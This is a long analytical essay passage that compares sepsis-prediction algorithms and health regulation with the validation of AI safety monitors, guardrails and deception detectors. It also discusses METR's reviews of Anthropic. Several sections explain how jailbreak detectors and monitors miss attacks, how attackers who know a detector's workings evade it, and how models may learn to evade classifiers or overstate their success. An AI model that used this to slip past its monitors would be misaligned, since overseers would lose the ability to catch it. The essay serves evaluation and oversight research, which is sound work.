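In October 2026 Anthropic announced broader terms. It gave six METR employees equipment, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬. The access normally excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval, but the company can require it to remove information in agreed categories, and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified. The misalignment review appeared five days after the announcement, but Anthropic had commissioned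 it under the older terms.

### Who pays the reviewers

Anthropic says an independent evaluator must own no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. METR did the Mythos 5.1 evaluation under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic is discussing arrangements in which non-profit evaluators would fund their own tests of some of the embedded work. It pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, though it says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or government.

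Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to oversee a company with thousands of staff and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

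The financial criticism is less direct. Gyges says METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. METR also received $10 million through a programme at the research organisation RAND. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

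The criticism about legal power is the strongest, because it would apply even if METR had no ties to anyone at Anthropic. A hospital's researchers can publish a poor result for Epic's model without asking Epic for access again. METR needs continued access to do its work, so it has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic. METR does not seem to have held back in its reviews so far, but readers can't know whether it would have written something different with more secure access.

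### How far to trust the reviewers' judgement

METR's earlier reviews also combined agreement with criticism. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

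METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was low, but thought the models of July 2026 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

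METR needed independent evidence about the model to decide in February that a badly supported conclusion was probably right. A reviewer who read only the developer's document could not have reached that verdict in this way.

METR's own accuracy is much harder to check than that of Epic's model, whose scores the Michigan researchers could compare with what happened to the patients. A catastrophe would be unlikely within a few months even if the true risk were several times higher than "low", so its absence is little evidence that the estimate was accurate. People can check narrower judgements, such as whether a monitor would catch a particular set of planted cases, so these would be better evidence of a reviewer's skill.

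The methods are also immature. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo 2026, for NPR) reported many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify. A model may also do well on alignment benchmarks because it learned to do so in training.

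Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists could form their own views. Readers could also tell whether an evaluator was rigorous or just friendly to the company. METR did not fully meet this standard even in the Hugging Face report, which included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

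Anthropic argues for a different arrangement. Because some safety information would help attackers or competitors, a trusted third party should see it and publish conclusions with reasons. This is sensible for details that are dangerous to reveal. The argument is weaker for totals, such as how many test cases a monitor missed, because a count can usually be published without explaining how any of the cases got past the monitor.

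## Which clinical failures to expect in AI monitors

Outsiders have tested few closed AI monitors, so a buyer deciding now how far to trust one must reason partly from similar products. Several writers on AI already use Epic's first sepsis model this way. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, cites it as a warning against relying on proprietary predictors without solid outside validation. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) pairs it with Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments. IBM publicised agreement with a panel of doctors as high as 96% for lung cancer, while a later Korean study found 49% agreement for colon cancer. Because the figures are for different cancers, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to IBM's figure being misleading.

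Such examples show that vendors' figures can mislead, but a guardrail will fail in the same way only if it shares the causes. In the table below, a match is strong if the same cause is present and researchers have seen a similar effect in AI monitors. It is partial if the cause works differently or affects only some products, and weak if it is based mainly on a plausible mechanism.

| Clinical failure | Closest feature of AI monitoring | Match |
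|---|---|---|
| A convenient label | Labels from AI judges, role-play or known attack prompts | Strong |
| Inputs that reveal what staff already know | Monitors that can see the model's own refusal | Weak |
| Scoring by patient when alerts come at every update | False alarm rates per message when agents take many steps | Partial |
| Thresholds that do not transfer between hospitals | Thresholds set on curated text and used on real traffic | Strong |
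| Changes in accuracy after installation | New attacks and frequent retraining | Partial |
| Alert fatigue | Human review of flagged sessions | Partial |
| Sellers who control the evidence | Private test sets and monitors that only the developer can run | Strong |

### Labels and leaked answers

Epic's first label came from hospital billing data, which was easy to collect but often misidentified who had sepsis. Reliable labels are harder to get for deception monitors. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough examples that can be confidently labelled as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something.

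A common substitute for real examples of strategic deception is to place a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it to lie. The model may only be playing a character, in which case a detector can score well by recognising role-play. Another substitute is a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare this conditioned behaviour to an opossum playing dead. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that its false statement is honest. Smith's team accepts labels taken from a model's written reasoning as sound for current models, but doubts that these will be enough in future. The Michigan researchers could replace billing codes with a better definition of sepsis, but there may not yet be a better label for strategic deception.

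Guardrails for ordinary misuse have a milder version of this problem. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that look inside a model for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. The researchers counted every jailbreak prompt as a true case, whether or not it worked. When they read 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only 3 contained harm that someone could act on. A detector's sensitivity to jailbreak prompts may therefore differ greatly from its sensitivity to jailbreaks that produce such harm. Tehabsim and colleagues present their figures as sensitivity to jailbreak prompts.

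A less obvious danger is that a monitor's inputs can leak the answer. Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could flag patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis and had begun treatment. Most guardrails run before anyone has looked at the exchange, so the closest equivalent is the monitored model's own refusal. A monitor that takes replies as input could flag a request because the model refused it. This would raise the monitor's score on a test of harmful requests, but the flagged exchanges would be the ones in which the user got no help. Testers can check for this by reporting sensitivity separately for requests that the model answered.

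The choice of test cases can also depend on what reviewers already know. OpenAI reports that its internal monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that this is weak evidence if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

### Thresholds, steps and updates

The evidence that AI monitors fail in the same way as clinical algorithms is strongest for thresholds. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then ran it on prompts from real users. The main detector flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless ones, depending on which language model it was reading. Thresholds set on one collection of real-user prompts transferred better to another, though not exactly. Resetting the threshold for real-user prompts reduced a simple probe's average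 detection rate on one model from 95% to 71%, so a seller who tested it only with curated prompts would have overstated both its specificity and its usable sensitivity.

This was hard to predict from AUROC. For one type of attack on a Llama 3 model, the main detector had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% setting. On a Llama 2 model, its detection of the same attack rose from 11% to 100% when the false alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. With false alarms held to about 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average for any model. These detectors are research tools, but a commercial vendor's threshold depends on its test data in the same way.

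Two other studies found the same weakness in monitors of different designs. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail that compares texts for similarity. Its threshold raised no alerts on 192 legitimate replies used to set it, but flagged 8% of new legitimate replies from one model and 36% from another. *SpecGuard* (2026) found that a detector for hidden triggers in language models still separated clean from triggered inputs when the task changed, but a threshold set on one task could be badly wrong for another. Epic's redesigned sepsis model likewise ranked patients' risk well but needed very different thresholds at different health systems.

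The unit of counting matters for AI agents too, though the bias may run the other way. Counting by patient hid repeated false alarms about the same person. A vendor of agent monitors is more likely to mislead buyers by quoting a rate per message. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a false alarm whenever any step of a harmless sequence triggers the monitor. If a monitor wrongly flags a share p of steps, and errors at different steps are independent, then for a session of n steps:

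share of harmless sessions flagged = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor raises false alarms independently on 0.1% of steps, 4.9% of 50-step sessions will contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster in the same sessions, which would make the share lower, but a buyer still needs to know whether the vendor's rate is per step or per session.

The clinical pattern of change after deployment only partly applies to AI monitors, because the monitors change as well as the traffic. Epic's first model had fixed weights, whereas *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes security teams that constantly retrain detectors to keep up with new threats. Retraining shifts the scores, so a customer's old threshold can start producing a different number of alerts. Berlin, who works at Cisco, reports that a recalibration step kept false alarm rates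 within 2.3% of their targets, in relative terms, for targets from 0.1% to 10%. A customer of a closed product would need to know whether the vendor does something similar.

Operators can also try to detect changes in traffic, but small changes are hard to detect. In an experiment from *Available Guardrails* (2026), monitoring caught a 2.5% shift in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) warns that harmless changes, such as traffic spikes, can also set off a shift alarm.

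### Alert fatigue and control of the evidence

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao et al., 2026) studied 510 alarms from monitors that judge AI agents' actions. Between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false, depending on the monitor and dataset. That is far better than most sepsis alerts, but benchmarks contain many more unsafe sessions than ordinary use does, which lowers the share of alarms that are false. True and false alarms had similar scores, so raising the threshold would have discarded true alarms along with false ones.

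Alert fatigue carries over from hospitals to AI monitors only where people read the alerts. When a guardrail blocks requests automatically, no reviewer gets tired, but false alarms block users' legitimate requests. Companies can also have another model check alerts before people see them. People will probably still make the serious decisions, such as whether to close an account or investigate a suspected sabotage attempt, so it matters that hospital staff responded most reliably to alerts that were rare or often correct.

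Sellers control the evidence at least as tightly in AI as in health care. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, told Contagion, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021), that the contents of a model's confidential information sheet are "determined entirely by the model developer". AI developers likewise have sole control over most published figures for their own monitors. Anthropic, for instance, reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts but, according to GovAI, not how many of those transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer.

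A vendor can also report only the best of many results. The main detector in Tehabsim and colleagues' study depends partly on a random seed, which determines its reference examples, among other things. They ran it with about 50 seeds on each of four models. The seed in the developers' release had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. This is very unlikely to be luck, although Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seed. A buyer should ask how many versions a vendor tried before reporting a figure.

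### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Suppose a company runs one million agent sessions a day, of which ten are harmful. The vendor says its monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, but on the company's own traffic the figures are 60% and 99%. The table shows the effect of each discrepancy alone and of both together. The last column assumes that staff can read 1,000 alerts a day and pick them at random.

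| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | PPV | Harmful sessions that staff find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.9 |
| 60% | 99.9% | 6 | about 1,000 | 0.6% | 6.0 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.9 |
| 60% | 99% | 6 | about 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.6 |

The drop in sensitivity looks much bigger, at 30 percentage points against 0.9. But it costs the company about three of the nine harmful sessions that staff would have found, while the drop in specificity costs eight. When harmful sessions are very rare:

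PPV ≈ sensitivity × base rate / false alarm rate

A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 60% reduces PPV by a third, while a drop in specificity from 99.9% to 99% multiplies the false alarm rate by ten and divides PPV by ten. At five minutes per alert, reviewing every alert would take about 10 full-time reviewers at the vendor's specificity and about 104 at the true specificity.

Lower sensitivity does more damage if the monitor blocks sessions by itself, because missed harmful sessions then rise from one a day to four regardless of how many people read alerts. For a harm as serious as help with a biological weapon, the three additional missed sessions could matter more than 9,000 additional interruptions.

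Reviewers could also start with the highest-scoring alerts, which would help if true alerts tended to score higher, but Yan and colleagues' results suggest that order may not work well.

A second monitor could check the first one's alerts. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, it would pass on about 8 of the 9 true alerts and 10 of the 1,000 false alerts, raising PPV to about 45%. That assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the second repeated half of the first one's false alerts, about 505 would remain and PPV would be 1.6%. Some overlap is likely, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A buyer should therefore test the two monitors together.

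### Adaptation, hidden failures and shared failures

Medical testing gives little guidance about deliberate misuse or evasion. Drug development is designed to find unintended harm and does not deal with people who want to use a product against others, according to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials. AI monitors face users who reword blocked requests and models that can learn to avoid detection. Anthropic modified a classifier it had built to watch its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Tehabsim and colleagues found large gaps using published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so the detectors would probably catch determined attackers less often than those results suggest.

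Missed cases are also harder to discover in AI monitoring than in hospitals. A patient whose sepsis the model misses usually becomes visibly ill and appears in the hospital's records, so the Michigan researchers could count the missed cases. A harmful session that the monitor misses may leave no sign that anyone recognises. Schirmer and colleagues describe the lack of true safety labels as an inherent difficulty of live monitoring. In the example above, with the vendor's figures, staff would have to read roughly a million unflagged sessions to find the one harmful session the monitor missed.

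Common misbehaviour is easier to measure than rare misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to examine 8,600 real transcripts for behaviour such as agents overstating their success. A sample that size would probably contain no cases of misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

If thousands of companies use the same hosted guardrail with the same settings, a wording that gets past it at one company will probably get past it at all of them. By contrast, Epic's first sepsis model did badly at some hospitals and moderately well at others, partly because their patients differed. Using several vendors may help less than expected, because their monitors may make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*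 (2026) cites a programming experiment in which a majority vote among five versions of a program improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their mistakes had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about everyone using one algorithm. They doubt that, in decisions such as hiring and lending, a single algorithm makes the same person more likely to be rejected everywhere. Their argument is less reassuring about monitors, because attackers can search for a shared weakness and then reuse it. However, the vendor can also repair a shared monitor for every customer at once.

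### Planted cases, replayed logs and quick replacement

A company can test its AI monitor by planting harmful sessions among real ones, which a hospital cannot do with sepsis. Airports have long tested screeners in a similar way, by projecting stored images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who found more of the planted items were also more likely to succeed in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. About 100 planted images per screener gave a minimally reliable comparison between screeners, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

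The planted images worked even though many were imperfect. Screeners at another airport had judged about a third unrealistic. People are worse at spotting targets that rarely appear, and planting images also counteracts this, which makes the airport method especially relevant to the people who review AI alerts.

In the million-session example, 100 planted cases would add almost nothing to the workload. If the monitor caught 90, its true sensitivity to cases like these would be between about 82% and 95%. If it caught 60, the range would be about 50% to 70%, which would rule out the vendor's figure. The result would apply only to harms the testers thought to plant, and only if neither the monitor nor the monitored model can recognise the fakes. Following each planted case until a person reads it would also fill the gap GovAI identified in Anthropic's figures.

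False alarms, the more damaging error for a review team, are easier still to measure. When only ten sessions in a million are harmful, almost every flag is false, so the share of traffic flagged nearly equals the false alarm rate. A company running a silent trial would see on the first day whether the monitor raised 1,000 flags or 10,000, and would know whether the vendor's specificity held. A smaller test can also be enough. If a monitor flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen harmless sessions, its false alarm rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The physician's essay recommends the same rule for deciding how many misuse attempts a developer needs to test.

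Companies can compare several monitoring products or versions by replaying the same stored sessions through each, as Anthropic did when it searched old transcripts again for incidents. Researchers can also rescore old hospital records, but those records already contain the doctors' tests and treatments. Replaying a session also cannot show how a user would have reacted to being blocked.

Vendors can replace a monitor quickly. Anthropic paused some training environments for several weeks and built and deployed a new classifier for them. Hospitals were much slower to replace Epic's first sepsis model. *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* criticises the idea of regulating AI like pharmaceuticals. The claim that AI can't be recalled is more convincing for models that people have already downloaded than for a monitor on the vendor's own servers. But fast replacement makes test results go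 out of date, so a buyer needs to repeat the planted cases and the silent trial after each update.

### Objections to the comparison

Epic's first sepsis model is a well-studied example of how vendors' claims fail, though a single product is little evidence of how often they do. The reasons to expect similar trouble in AI monitors are the causes of failure they share with clinical algorithms and the results of direct tests of AI detectors. The results on thresholds would be a good reason for local validation even without the sepsis model.

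Some vendors' claims also held up, including those for Epic's deterioration model and its redesigned sepsis model. Buyers should therefore expect mixed results, but they can make a reasonable guess about which AI claims will hold. Guardrails against openly harmful requests should be among the easier products to validate, because what they detect is already present in the text, as retinopathy is in a photograph. Monitors that infer a hidden intention or predict a later action are more like sepsis models.

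*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from medicine and transport but also explains why AI is harder to evaluate. Generative systems have no fixed purpose, and the same input can produce different outputs, which is a reason not to apply a clinical test unchanged to a general-purpose model. A monitor usually has a narrower job, but if it is itself a language model, its outputs can still vary, so a tester should run each case several times. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) applies the Epic case more directly, proposing a comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together. For an AI monitor, this would show whether reviewers catch more harm with its alerts than without them.

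The most serious policy objection is that secrecy protects a monitor. An attacker who knows the threshold and can see the score could rewrite a request until it passes. Tehabsim and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who knew how a detector worked changed a model's internal signals to evade it. Publishing the weights, the exact rules or examples of missed attacks could therefore make a monitor less effective.

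Independent validation does not require any of that to be public. The Michigan team tested Epic's sepsis model with their own hospital's scores and records, although Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Transparency* states that Epic's claim of trade secrecy prevented independent researchers from testing it. Sellers can keep the workings of their monitors secret, as in the retinopathy studies, and testers can keep the cases secret, as the Project AIR researchers did. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and found that every one gave auditors some way to see confidential information.

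If attackers learn from published results that a monitor misses nearly every attack of one type, they will use that type, so a vendor may reasonably ask for time to fix the weakness first. Publishing the overall false alarm rate, the number of test cases and the source of the labels would help attackers very little. Attackers with an ordinary account can also look for weaknesses by trial and error, so keeping overall results secret mostly leaves buyers uninformed.

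### Predictions

These predictions concern independent tests of commercial or developer-run AI monitors published by the end of 2028. The cut-offs are judgements based on the evidence so far.

1. False alarm rates will vary widely between customers. When testers run one product at one threshold on traffic from at least five customers, the highest rate will usually be at least three times the lowest.
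2. Sensitivity will fall on new cases. For at least two thirds of products, it will be 10 or more percentage points below the vendor's figure when testers write their own examples of the same harm.
3. Ranking will hold up better than thresholds. At least a third of products will have an AUROC within 0.05 of the vendor's figure, but most of these will have at least twice the false alarm rate that the vendor stated.
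4. Vendors' silent trials will mostly prove reliable about alert volume. If outsiders repeat one on the same service within six months, the share of traffic flagged will usually be within a factor of two of the vendor's figure.
5. Results for deception monitors will depend heavily on the label. When two teams label the same transcripts using different definitions of deception, the same monitor's AUROC will usually differ by at least 0.1.
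6. Planted cases will get lost after the first flag. Where a developer publishes both figures, the share that reaches a human reviewer will usually be at least 10 percentage points below the share that the first stage flags.
7. At least one widely used guardrail will fail for many customers at once, when a published bypass halves its sensitivity at default settings. The vendor will repair it within 30 days.

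If false alarm rates turn out to be similar across customers and sensitivity holds up on new cases, the record of clinical algorithms is a poor guide to AI monitors. Buyers could then rely on vendors' figures much more than hospitals should have.

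## What disclosure and validation rules have done in health care

Regulators, hospitals and Epic have tried to narrow the gap between the performance vendors report and the performance hospitals see. There is far more evidence about what these remedies require than about what they achieve. Most came after the 2021 Michigan study, so one way to judge them is to ask whether they would have exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model sooner.

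### Why the FDA did not review the first model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software. *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* (Zhang, Mattie and colleagues, 2022) names three products besides Epic's sepsis model that give early warnings from live patient data, all under FDA oversight. The agency had placed a competing sepsis detector, AWARE, in its moderate-to-high-risk class. Yet hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's model without any visible regulatory review.

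The FDA had traditionally not regulated electronic record systems, and Epic built its sepsis model into one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 then exempted decision-support software from regulation if it makes recommendations whose basis clinicians can review. Draft guidance in 2019 distinguished software that recommends a decision from software that drives one. Zhang and colleagues call this distinction imprecise. A sepsis score is only one of many things a doctor considers, but a wrong score can still change the decision. According to an FDA presentation, the final guidance appeared in September 2022, so the agency had issued only drafts while hospitals were adopting the model.

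The 2022 guidance closed much of the gap on paper. MedTech Dive reports that it brought software that gives a risk score or probability for a condition under device regulation. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempts software only if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must give health professionals recommendations rather than a specific diagnosis or directive, and must let them independently check the basis for those recommendations. The guidance's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and sends an alert. The FDA reasons that a doctor making an urgent decision has little time to check how the software reached its answer and is more likely to trust it.

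The FDA's commissioner presented the 2026 revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, and it did loosen some rules. For example, the National Law Review notes that the agency removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and the revised guidance still includes the sepsis example.

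Guidance is not legally binding, however, and defining sepsis alerts as devices has not made every vendor get them reviewed. MedCity News (2026) reports that many sepsis tools have run without FDA review as general decision-support software, and that Bayesian Health became the first company with clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor in spring 2026. If so, neither version of Epic's model had such clearance by then, although hundreds of hospitals were already using the newer version.

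### Two sepsis tools that the FDA reviewed

In April 2024 the FDA authorised its first AI tool for predicting or diagnosing sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis. It has a narrower use than Epic's model. Doctors are meant to use it only when they already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, and it gives one score instead of a new one every 15 minutes. Because every patient it scores has had a culture ordered, the tool cannot appear accurate just by treating that order as a sign of sepsis, but it also cannot alert doctors to cases they do not already suspect.

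The order from FDA (2024) set conditions for all later products of this type, and several of those conditions address weaknesses of Epic's first model. A company must justify its definition of sepsis clinically, which would be hard for a definition based on hospital billing. It must test the product on representative patients whose data it did not use for training, and report results by study site and demographic group. After launch, it must monitor accuracy in real use and tell users how the product is performing.

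These conditions require neither an independent tester nor a minimum number of patients. The company submits its own evidence, and the FDA reviews it. Prenosis's study covered 750 people at three sites, according to MedTech Dive. Epic had far more data for its first model, but a large dataset doesn't make up for a poor label.

Bayesian Health's product is more like Epic's in that it continuously monitors all adult patients in emergency departments and hospitals, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The FDA (2026) clearance document describes a test on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. Software first ruled out visits with no sign of infection and related organ failure. Physicians then judged the rest without seeing the software's results.

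| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 784 | 969 |
| Not flagged, or flagged at the wrong time | 48 | 6,715 | 6,763 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 | 7,732 |

Sensitivity was 79.4% and specificity 89.5%. About 19% of the patients listed as flagged in the table had sepsis. Some patients triggered several flags, and only 221 of the 1,895 flags (11.7%) were correct.

The study's preset target required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity met the target easily, but the interval for sensitivity ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. To pass, the device would have had to detect about 198 of the 233 cases, 13 more than it did. The FDA cleared it anyway, judging from the results as a whole that it was "substantially equivalent" to the ImmunoScore. That legal test compares a new device with one already on the market, even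 if, as here, the older device performs an easier task.

The published figures also don't show whether the device flags sepsis before doctors suspect it, the question that proved most damaging to Epic's first model. The study counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, and the device's inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, so some correct flags may have followed a doctor's own suspicion. The public summary gives no separate accuracy figure for flags raised before treatment.

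If Epic had needed a review like this, it would probably have exposed the first model's shortfall, because a test at any three of the ten hospitals in the Michigan and nine-hospital studies would have produced results below Epic's range. But a company can choose its test sites, and the model did better in some other places. The Bayesian case also suggests that a disappointing result would have become public but might not have kept the product off the market. Buyers would still have benefited, because they could have read the result before installing the model.

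Recalls are a weaker safeguard, because someone first has to notice that the software failed. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) explain in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that patients mostly don't know the software exists, and that staff may not report an error or may blame something else. When Epic's model missed a patient at Michigan, the hospital's records showed a case of sepsis but not a software fault. A low number of recalls would therefore be poor evidence that such tools work.

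### The disclosure rule and the plan to cut it

In late 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), which certifies health record software, finalised HTI-1, a disclosure rule for predictive tools that vendors supply as part of certified products. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 facts that vendors must disclose about how each tool was built, validated and maintained. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them, including who developed and funded the tool, what it predicts, its intended use and the uses it was not designed for. Vendors must also describe the training and test data and say whether the tool uses information about patients' demographics, social circumstances or health status.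 They had until the end of 2024 to give users all this information in plain language.

For Epic's first model, these disclosures would have given hospitals clues about how well it might work, but no independent test results. Hospitals would have seen that the data came from three health systems and were several years old. A good description might also have shown that the model used antibiotic orders as an input and billing records as its label. But Epic says that customers could already see the formula and accuracy figures, and hundreds of hospitals installed the model anyway. HTI-1 requires vendors to describe existing tests but does not require anyone to run new ones. The most useful disclosure might have been that nobody outside Epic had validated the model, if that had prompted some hospitals to test it themselves.

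It is unclear how completely vendors have filled in the list or how often hospital staff read it. A letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares these disclosures, often called model cards, to nutrition labels. Like a nutrition label, a model card is only as reliable as the measurements behind it.

ONC now proposes to "fully remove" the model-card requirements, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its summary of the proposed HTI-5 rule. The rule would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and the model-card change is one of those revisions. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency's reasons are the White House's deregulatory policy and a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

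The second reason is weak because the requirement had been in force for only about a year when the agency proposed to remove it, and model cards may have benefits that nobody has demonstrated. Still, the lack of evidence puts the burden on supporters of model cards to show that hospitals choose or use software differently because of them. HTI-5 was still a proposal in August 2026, when The Regulatory Review criticised it. Unless the government has finalised it since then, vendors must still make these disclosures in December 2026.

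### How many hospitals test models themselves

A hospital can test a model without waiting for a regulator by comparing the model's scores with its own patients' records. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a national survey that asked hospitals whether they do this. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems. Of these, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 74% had tested for bias, such as a higher false alarm rate in one racial group. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, at 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias.

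Few of the remaining hospitals reported doing no testing. For accuracy, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that reported testing none of their models. The survey went to chief executives with a request that the person who knew most about the hospital's IT answer it. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, staff who rely on the alerts probably don't know either.

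MedTech Dive reports that 61% of hospitals using predictive models in the 2023 survey had tested their accuracy locally, while Chang and colleagues found 80% in the same year. The lower figure probably counts only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, for which Chang and colleagues give 63%.

The table shows which hospitals test less. Its percentages also appear to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, because their averages match the 71% and 57% above.

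| Hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% |
| All others | 74% | 60% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 52% | 45% |

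*Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that hospitals in the most deprived areas also tested less in 2023. Independent hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI (37% did in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems), which limits the number of patients affected.

Small hospitals have fewer staff and also take longer to collect enough cases for a reliable test. A hospital needs roughly 100 sepsis cases to distinguish an AUROC of 0.63 from Epic's lowest figure of 0.76, with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. If 7% of its patients had sepsis, as at Michigan, it would need about 1,400 hospitalisations to get that many cases. Michigan Medicine admits that many patients in about two weeks, but a hospital with three admissions a day would need more than a year.

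These percentages probably overstate how much useful testing takes place. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, though the researchers weighted the responses to correct for this. The survey also did not ask which definition of the disease hospitals used or what they did with their test results. A hospital could answer yes if its parent system had run the test elsewhere, but a good result at one member hospital may not apply to another, as the nine-hospital study of Epic's first model showed. Wong and colleagues, who tested Epic's redesigned model, write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them internally.

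Local testing is the only remedy known to have exposed the first model's problem, since the Michigan study was done by a hospital that already used the model. Any large customer could have run the same test from 2017 on if it had chosen a sound definition of sepsis and stopped counting scores once sepsis had begun. Some hospitals may have found the problem earlier and not published it, which would have protected their own patients without warning anyone else.

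*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, including tools outside the record system. The survey covers adoption and suppliers but not testing, so it does not show whether testing has increased since 2024.

### Epic's testing software

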